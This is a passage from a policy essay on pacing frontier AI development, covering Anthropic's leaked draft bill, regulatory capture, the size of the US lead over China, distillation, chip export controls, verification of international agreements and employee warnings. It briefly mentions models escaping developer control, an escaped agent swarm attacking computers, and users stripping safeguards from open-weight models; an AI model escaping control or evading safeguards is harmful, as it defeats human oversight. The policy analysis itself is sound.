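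A testing requirement would not by itself ban open-weight models, since developers could have them tested before publishing them, but the standard for passing could be hard to meet. A sensible tester would assume that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a model with dangerous knowledge might pass if its developer kept the weights private and fail if the developer released them. Above some level of capability, few open-weight models would pass. That would burden their developers heavily, but it would reflect a real difference in risk. Epoch AI's Firefox test suggests that this difference already matters for hacking.

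American companies that build on these models would also lose. On a podcast in July, Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He named two companies, Thinking Machines and the coding-tool maker Cursor, that had further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own data. Anthropic sells a rival coding tool, so it would gain if Cursor had fewer cheap models to build on. But Sacks was disputing the idea that Chinese models are tainted by stolen intellectual property. Restricting models on that ground is a separate policy from pacing frontier development, and a law could do either without the other.

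The July letter is also a problem for a simple version of Stigler's theory, in which an industry has one interest and gets the regulation it wants. Microsoft, which hosts the letter on its website, rents customers the computing power to run open-weight models, while Anthropic earns its money from closed models. A law that suited one company could cost the other a lot, which makes it harder for them to capture a regulator together.

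### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October, Anthropic faced the opposite complaint, that the rules it wanted were too light. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

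*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the leaked bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack did too little harm to meet that test by itself. To block a model that did meet it, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended the model.

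According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not laws on child safety. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden much the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

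Hashim thought the draft read like "Anthropic’s business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft would have required the court to consider the harm a blocking order did to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Anthropic was on the defensive, despite having "long been seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" (Gold 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

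Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised within days to revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his statement. Cimino wrote that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that states should keep an important role in matters such as standards for evaluators. He also defended including an override, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that leaves states free to add their own. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and thought the limits on blocking models looked like a choice to put business interests first.

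The argument resumed after Amodei's November essay, which called for a federal law that would mainly set a floor. In a post on 7 December, he replied to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support his proposals. According to the translation by 凤凰网科技, he took responsibility for two mistakes with the October draft, saying that it should not have been packaged to look like a complete bill and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He said he had not read the draft because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He denied that Anthropic's public and private positions had ever differed, and promised to support state and federal bills to the extent that they fit his five principles.

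Amodei's explanation is believable, because congressional offices had asked for legislative language and the company had published the underlying framework in June. But Anthropic's spokesperson first defended the draft, and the company promised changes only after the leak. The drafts a company circulates privately are better evidence of the law it would settle for than its chief executive's published writing. Judging by this draft, Anthropic would have settled for much less than the November plan.

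But the episode does not fit Sacks's version of capture. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Cheap audits would not keep start-ups out of the market. The draft would have protected Anthropic mainly from the government, which had forced it to suspend two models in June. Overriding state laws might even help small developers, who can least afford to comply with several sets of rules. As Parekh notes, President Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, so on this point the leaked draft was closer to the administration's position than Amodei's November plan is.

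### Regulation on someone else's terms

Sacks uses Anthropic's commercial interest to argue against an AI regulator. Dave Karpf is also concerned about that interest, but he wants regulation and objects to letting the leading company design it. He grants that Amodei is sincere but considers the September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". For example, the government would require every company to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, which would raise rivals' costs but barely affect Anthropic's.

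Karpf is most specific about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who are heavily invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He argues that bank supervisors are different because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

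In November, Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which answers the last of these points but not the problem of pay. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a position similar to Karpf's. He calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei answers, in the post translated by 凤凰网科技, that companies know things about regulation that outsiders miss. His example is whether an agency should be able to block models at will or have to justify its decisions, perhaps to a court. He has observed that agencies that must explain their decisions tend to be stricter in practice, even though unlimited power sounds stricter. Agencies with arbitrary power, he says, often have no need to be rigorous and may end up approving more. He admits that Anthropic is not free of bias.

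That argument is plausible, and secret discretion makes it easier for an agency to do favours. But a company that wanted to be hard to stop would also make this argument. Mowshowitz's alternative addresses both worries fairly well. The government could take a dangerous model down at once through a formal procedure, and the company could then quickly challenge the order in court.

### Why a motive is not enough

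A company can gain from a good rule. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It came to support an international treaty to limit them, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol, is one of the most successful environmental agreements. American dairy farmers also gained when Congress taxed margarine in 1886, supposedly to protect consumers from fraud, but that tax did the public little good. Although the motives in the two cases were similar, independent scientists could show that CFCs were doing the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

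The motive still matters when people have to take the company's word for something. If the case for a waiting period rested only on Anthropic's descriptions of its unreleased models, the company's commercial interest would be a good reason for doubt. The same caution applies to the other side, since Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-up investors and chip sellers have money at stake in avoiding a mandate.

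Lawmakers do not need to determine anyone's motives, because they can write the law so that the largest companies gain less from it. Each way of doing this has a drawback.

| How large companies could gain | What would reduce the gain | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits take a bigger share of a small developer's revenue | Fees in proportion to revenue, and duties that increase in steps | Growing developers get less scrutiny |
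| A waiting period preserves the leader's position | A wait only for models that advance the frontier | The regulator has to compare rivals' unreleased models |
| Old models escape the approval that new ones need | The same standard for both | Customers may lose models they rely on |
| Companies choose and pay their own evaluators | A regulator that assigns evaluators and pays them from a levy, with a delay before they can join a company they have assessed | Good evaluators are harder to recruit |
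| A weak federal law overrides stricter state laws | A federal floor | Developers have to follow several sets of rules |

Amodei already supports the federal floor. The other changes would disadvantage Anthropic more, particularly a waiting period that let rivals catch up. Before drafting legislation, Congress could ask the company to endorse those changes publicly.

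## Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

A US law that treated every American developer fairly could still help their Chinese rivals, because it would not slow the Chinese companies. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson made this objection on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to Duster, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson said on CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

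The objection is a chain of four claims:

1. The US lead is small.
2. Losing it would matter decisively.
3. A US mandate would bind only US companies.
4. China would not slow down as well.

Proponents of pacing accept part of the objection that a slowdown would give China the lead. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That is true only if the lead is long enough to cover the slowdown or China slows down too.

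### How large the lead is

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so most estimates of the US lead compare open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, and the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The same chart can therefore support a lead of two months or three, depending on the date used.

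Other general measures give a slightly larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, compared with three in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by fitting METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

The gap is wider in some areas. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, which was made by the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

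Estimates of how quickly open models catch up can vary greatly with the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o 71 days after GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combined four benchmarks and concluded that open models caught up only when DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

The US government's tests measure the gap in scores rather than months. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That result is more than a year old, and Moonshot has since overtaken DeepSeek on the index Raschka uses.

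All these estimates leave out unreleased models. American companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan. If Chinese companies release theirs sooner, the true American lead is longer than the estimates. But Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, and nobody outside the companies can compare the two countries' unreleased models. For released models, the evidence supports an American lead of three or four months in general ability, and perhaps six to ten in hacking and on tests that developers have not seen.

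The trend is also uncertain. Mozilla estimated in September that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months even without a slowdown. But METR estimated in November that the task length of the leading models was doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would never catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) criticises the simple story that China is sure to catch up, and argues that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability, because further investment requires revenue.

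### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how widely American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

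The report confirms that Chinese models are good enough for serious commercial use, which supports the claim that the US lead is small. But these companies switched for lower prices and models they could adapt, not because China had overtaken the United States. Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored within two points of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Companies that want to download and adapt a model also have less choice among American models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure and about three months behind Kimi. That gap arose without any pacing law, because leading US developers keep their best models closed.

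A mandate could hinder American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models if Congress required safety tests that few open-weight models could pass. Congress could also require Chinese models to pass the same tests before US companies used them, much as the European Union regulates foreign AI products sold there. The mandate would then cover Chinese models in the American market, though it could not stop a Chinese company from training its next model at home.

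### Whether the lead is decisive

A three-month lead would not normally decide much between two large economies, because businesses take longer than that to adopt a new model and many are content with one that is slightly behind. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" makes more sense if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away for good. In that case, even a few weeks could matter at the critical moment.

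In the same remarks, Trump said that the dire warnings about AI were exaggerated. A person can hold both views only by assuming that AI will be powerful enough to decide the contest between the superpowers and that its developers will keep it under control without slowing down. Anyone who doubts the second assumption should also doubt that developing such AI first would mean winning the contest.

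A lead also helps with defence, even without runaway progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that US companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking, American defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws a new closed model can exploit before anyone can download an equally capable model. A slowdown that shortened the US lead by three months would remove about half of that time.

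Some writers think the AI race is partly an American invention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces US fears to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and argues that the race story may misrepresent China's aims. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this reading, because its main targets concern adoption, such as getting AI agents and smart devices into 70% of key sectors by 2027. A US rule that slowed frontier research would have little effect on a contest over adoption. But a government can pursue adoption while its companies pursue something more ambitious, and DeepSeek openly says its goal is artificial general intelligence.

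### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a Chinese developer is *L* months behind and continues at normal speed, while a mandate cuts US progress to a fraction *s* of its normal rate. The rival gains 1 − *s* months of progress on the leader every month, so it catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

Adding a 90-day wait to every six months of work cuts progress to two-thirds of normal speed, if all work stops during the wait. A six-month lead then lasts 18 months.

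That formula treats the rival as fully independent. Now suppose that a share *d* of its progress depends on the frontier, because it uses methods that US companies publish or trains its models on the outputs of theirs. When the frontier slows down, that share slows down with it. The rival's speed falls from 1 to (1 − *d*) + *ds*, and it gains only (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) months on the leader each month. The lead now lasts

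*L* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)) months.

If *d* is one half, the six-month lead lasts 36 months instead of 18. The table shows how many months other leads would last at two-thirds speed.

| Lead at the start | *d* = 0 | *d* = ¼ | *d* = ½ | *d* = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 6 months | 18 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| 9 months | 27 | 36 | 54 | 108 |

Johnson was right about a moratorium. If US progress stopped completely, an independent rival would close a three-month lead in three months. A waiting period is much less risky, since two-thirds speed is a pessimistic assumption. In Lifland's median case, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Against an independent rival, one month of a three-month lead would remain, and if *d* were one half, two months would remain. Lifland wants many years of slowdown, which no plausible lead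 could cover, so his preferred policy does depend on China's agreement.

The formulas also assume that both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If Chinese developers had not sped up, Anthropic could slow down by a third and still progress a third faster than they did. But the gap would then have grown quickly, whereas Epoch AI's average for it rose only from three months to four. So Chinese developers have probably sped up too, either by automating their own research or by copying faster.

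### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Nobody has measured *d*, but several pieces of evidence suggest it is well above zero. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic campaigns for tighter restrictions on China, so it has an interest in making this look serious. Still, the companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble if the outputs did not help them.

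DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how much distillation can achieve. DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the reasoning of a mid-sized model from Alibaba. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 47%, while training on R1's outputs brought it to about 73%. DeepSeek also cautioned that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close to the leader without enabling it to overtake.

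Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers could make considerable progress on their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish original methods that American companies are free to use. Published ideas would also remain available during a slowdown, so *d* might be high at first and then fall as Chinese researchers made their own advances. The formula, which keeps *d* constant, would then overstate how long the lead lasts.

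Whether a slowdown helps China also depends on how the mandate is designed. Amodei's waiting period would not delay customers' access to a new model, so a Chinese developer using false accounts could spend the 90 days training on the model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to check who their customers are, or by starting the wait while the model is still private. The Institute for Progress treats distillation of US models as a separate issue for federal policy.

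Theft would do more damage than distillation. A Chinese group that stole a frontier model's weights would eliminate the lead in a day, whatever the value of *s*. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is partly meant to prevent this. At worst, the delay shortens the company's lead by six weeks, which seems worthwhile if it makes theft of the whole lead much less likely. The Institute for Progress also wants the government to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in one of its own facilities.

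### Chips and the dispute between Amodei and Huang

The United States can also preserve its lead by slowing China down. It bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, who need them to train models and run experiments. If the ban held Chinese progress to 80% of normal speed, an independent rival six months behind would take 45 months to catch up with a leader moving at two-thirds speed, compared with 18 months if the rival moved at normal speed. If the ban held China to two-thirds speed as well, the rival would never catch up. Export controls are central to Amodei's plan because they could give the United States time to slow down without losing its lead.

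However, Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and smugglers have brought restricted chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is about a million chips of the H100 generation, Nvidia's leading product in 2023.

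In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power overseas. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. According to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If the administration wants both tight controls and good relations with China, it will sometimes have to choose between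 them.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes Amodei on both chips and pacing. Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026) reported that Huang told a conference audience in September to run as fast as they could and that "we don't need any new laws", hours after Amodei had spoken on the same stage. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. By early December he was back in charge, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as standing firm on sales to China.

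Huang argues that licensed chip sales to China preserve American influence, while restrictions give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market to grow in. Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Each man's position suits his company, because Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

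They differ mainly on how soon China would make good chips of its own if it could not buy American ones. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for it as China builds up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. The lack of orders suggests that China wants independence from American chips whether or not Nvidia may sell them, which weakens Huang's case for selling. But earlier controls may be one reason why it wants this so much. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, which suggests that the controls were working, at least in the short run.

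The Institute for Progress wants to extend the US lead while preparing to pace AI development. A reader of Fist and Khan's post objected that extending the lead presumably means speeding up the same frontier research that pacing would slow. The two aims conflict if the extra lead comes from developing American models faster, but not if it comes from better security and fewer chips for China.

### What China has said

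Chinese officials talk more about keeping AI under control than about slowing it down. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence until the brakes work, according to Brian Tse's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025). Ding's comparison could support pacing, but it is also compatible with developing AI very fast once safeguards are ready.

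Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials use this system largely to control political content, so it is weak evidence that China would limit dangerous capabilities. But it does show that Beijing has the legal power to hold back its companies.

Some Chinese AI companies have shown concern about AI's risks, though in ways that don't amount to an offer to slow down. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and so promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 20 years and that technology companies should act as society's defenders. Moonshot removed material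 about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still hacks far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. At the September summit they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Their statements match closely, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Later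 that month Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers set up to prevent misunderstandings. If an escaped swarm of agents attacked Chinese computers, it could greatly help Beijing decide whether the attack was deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

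The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The United States is reluctant too. Trump said in September that he was unwilling to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States has not proposed a slowdown, so the claim that China would not slow down is untested. Fudan University (2026) published a more hopeful assessment after an earlier summit in May, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

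### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a shared slowdown is "Plan A", described in *AI 2040* by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries would regulate AI jointly and track 98.5% of AI chips, which would run in audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would still advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause once models were about as able as human geniuses, to do alignment research before deploying millions of them. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes it would be about ten years before someone could build a significant amount of computing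 power that inspectors could not track.

Change would still feel fast under this slowdown. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, growth would still amount to roughly a doubling each year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a stricter draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would cap the computing power used to train any model and restrict research that could get around the cap. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that verification could leak sensitive information, but considers this better than a race.

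Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that a shared danger does not settle who ends up with more power. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but Washington is most likely to reject them. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Friedman argues, Beijing would see it as containment. Better verification cannot resolve this, because the two sides would disagree even if each could see everything the other was doing.

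Friedman has identified the hardest political problem, but the size of the American lead affects its difficulty. A president would find it easier to trade away a three-month lead than a three-year one, particularly if China were likely to catch up anyway.

### What inspectors would have to find

Large training runs are the easiest activity to detect. A gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and satellites can photograph its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

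Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers train their models in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat only short stretches of the training to confirm that the snapshots matched the record. This would require chips whose owners could not tamper with the snapshots, and a way to do the checking without learning the developer's secrets.

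In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. Together, these could have a good chance of catching a violation that any one of them missed. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Satellites, power records, on-site inspection and whistleblowers are available now. Tamper-proof chips and methods for checking what a chip has computed without revealing confidential information need more work.

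Even if 98.5% of chips were tracked, a cheat could use the rest to train a large model in secret. Suppose the two countries owned 10 million chips as powerful as an H100. The untracked 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, around 20 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The cheat would still have only about a sixty-sixth of the computing power available to declared projects. Hidden chips would matter most during a pause, when declared projects were stopped.

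About a million restricted chips are already in China, so current practice is far from 98.5%. Inspectors would have advantages that export officers lack, such as the right to visit data centres and factories. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so counting new chips is feasible if China opens its factories to inspection. Finding chips that have already disappeared is harder.

Inspectors would struggle most with automated research, which is also what most worries proponents of pacing. AI systems can do research by writing code and running many small experiments rather than one giant training run, and from outside this looks much like serving customers. Network traffic can help to tell large training runs from ordinary use, because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data. But in reinforcement learning a model spends most of its time attempting tasks, which looks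 more like ordinary use.

An international version of Amodei's waiting period would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to know which model a company's researchers were using and for what purpose. In the United States, embedded evaluators could find this out by sitting beside the researchers, but it is hard to imagine DeepSeek giving American evaluators such access, or Anthropic giving it to Chinese ones. A cap on training would be easier to check but would target the danger less precisely.

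Fist and colleagues want to fund verification research. The Institute for Progress also recommends using the bilateral dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. This work would be worthwhile even without an agreement, because neither government can sensibly promise to slow down until it can check on the other.

### Whether cheating would pay

Sceptics think no agreement could last, because a country would gain so much by cheating and run so little risk of being caught. Their best evidence is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Software is even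 easier to hide than a germ laboratory, and a stolen or secretly trained model fits on a few disks.

Supporters of an agreement reply that arms control worked much better where countries limited things they could count. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. The negotiators of the 1963 partial test ban covered only the nuclear tests they could verify. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Similarly, the United States and China could begin by limiting very large training runs and leave smaller experiments for later.

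Verification does not have to be perfect either. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, considered it good enough if a country could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles made little difference when each superpower had thousands of warheads, so neither had much reason to risk cheating.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weakest here. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a small secret project might produce a decisive advantage, so inspectors could not safely ignore it. Governments can also be slow to respond to violations. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. At the present rate of AI progress, a five-year delay like that would make an agreement nearly worthless.

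How quickly inspectors need to detect a secret programme depends on the size of the lead. Suppose both countries pause while the United States is three months ahead. A secret Chinese programme running at normal speed would catch up in three months, so inspections twice a year would be too slow. If the programme had so few chips that it ran at a quarter of normal speed, it would need a year, and the same inspections would leave at least six months to respond.

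## Whether employees' statements are signalling

Neither government would let inspectors into its data centres unless it believed AI was dangerous, and much of the public testimony about the danger comes from AI company employees. Some critics dismiss this testimony as signalling because they think employees give it to look responsible or important, so outsiders should learn little about AI from it.

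### What the critics object to

Some critics object that signing a letter requires no sacrifice. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that people inside the industry, including at Google DeepMind, accused the July signatories of virtue signalling. It lists Samira Khan among the critics who thought the signatories were claiming moral superiority without doing anything. The newsletter largely agreed: "Saying we should take action is not the same as taking action." Chief scientists and co-founders could have proposed a date, drafted criteria or assembled a coalition, but the letter contains none of these.

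Others object that the request is too vague to bind anyone. Nolan called the language "slightly vague". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a much stronger letter, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean anything from containing today's agents to preventing human extinction, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the extra signatures. Lauren Deason of Meta, who signed the letter, also wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means.

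A more cynical view is that warnings advertise the product by implying that a company afraid of its own model must have built something powerful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as Scientific American reported. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Both were reacting to Anthropic's June post, not to the employees' letter.

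The timing of that post also looked suspicious, because Anthropic published it days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics of the July letter suspected a different commercial motive, that leading companies wanted rules to keep out competitors. Recruitment could be a motive too, since Amodei says responsible practices attract staff.

In October, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, asked Amodei how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno called such talk "panic-inducing commentary". Moreno thought the warnings should put investors off, whereas Riedl's complaint implies that they attract investors. Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November, so the warnings did not scare investors away, but that does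 not show that they attracted any.

The timing argument is also weaker for the July letter than for the June post. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the letter, which is a simpler explanation for the letter's date. Anthropic was preparing its share sale from June to November, so a warning at any point then would have looked suspicious.

### When a statement is believable

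In everyday use, "signalling" means showing off without much effort or sacrifice, but economists use the word in almost the opposite sense. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. If able people find studying easier, a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing, because the others would find it too hard to be worth getting. So a signal works only if the effort or sacrifice it requires puts off people who lack the quality in question.

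Suppose a reputation for caring about safety is worth $20,000 to any AI researcher, and a researcher who is worried about AI would also give up $100,000 to warn the public. Worried and unworried researchers will both sign a letter if signing costs them $1,000 in time and awkwardness. If speaking out costs either kind $80,000, only the worried ones will do it.

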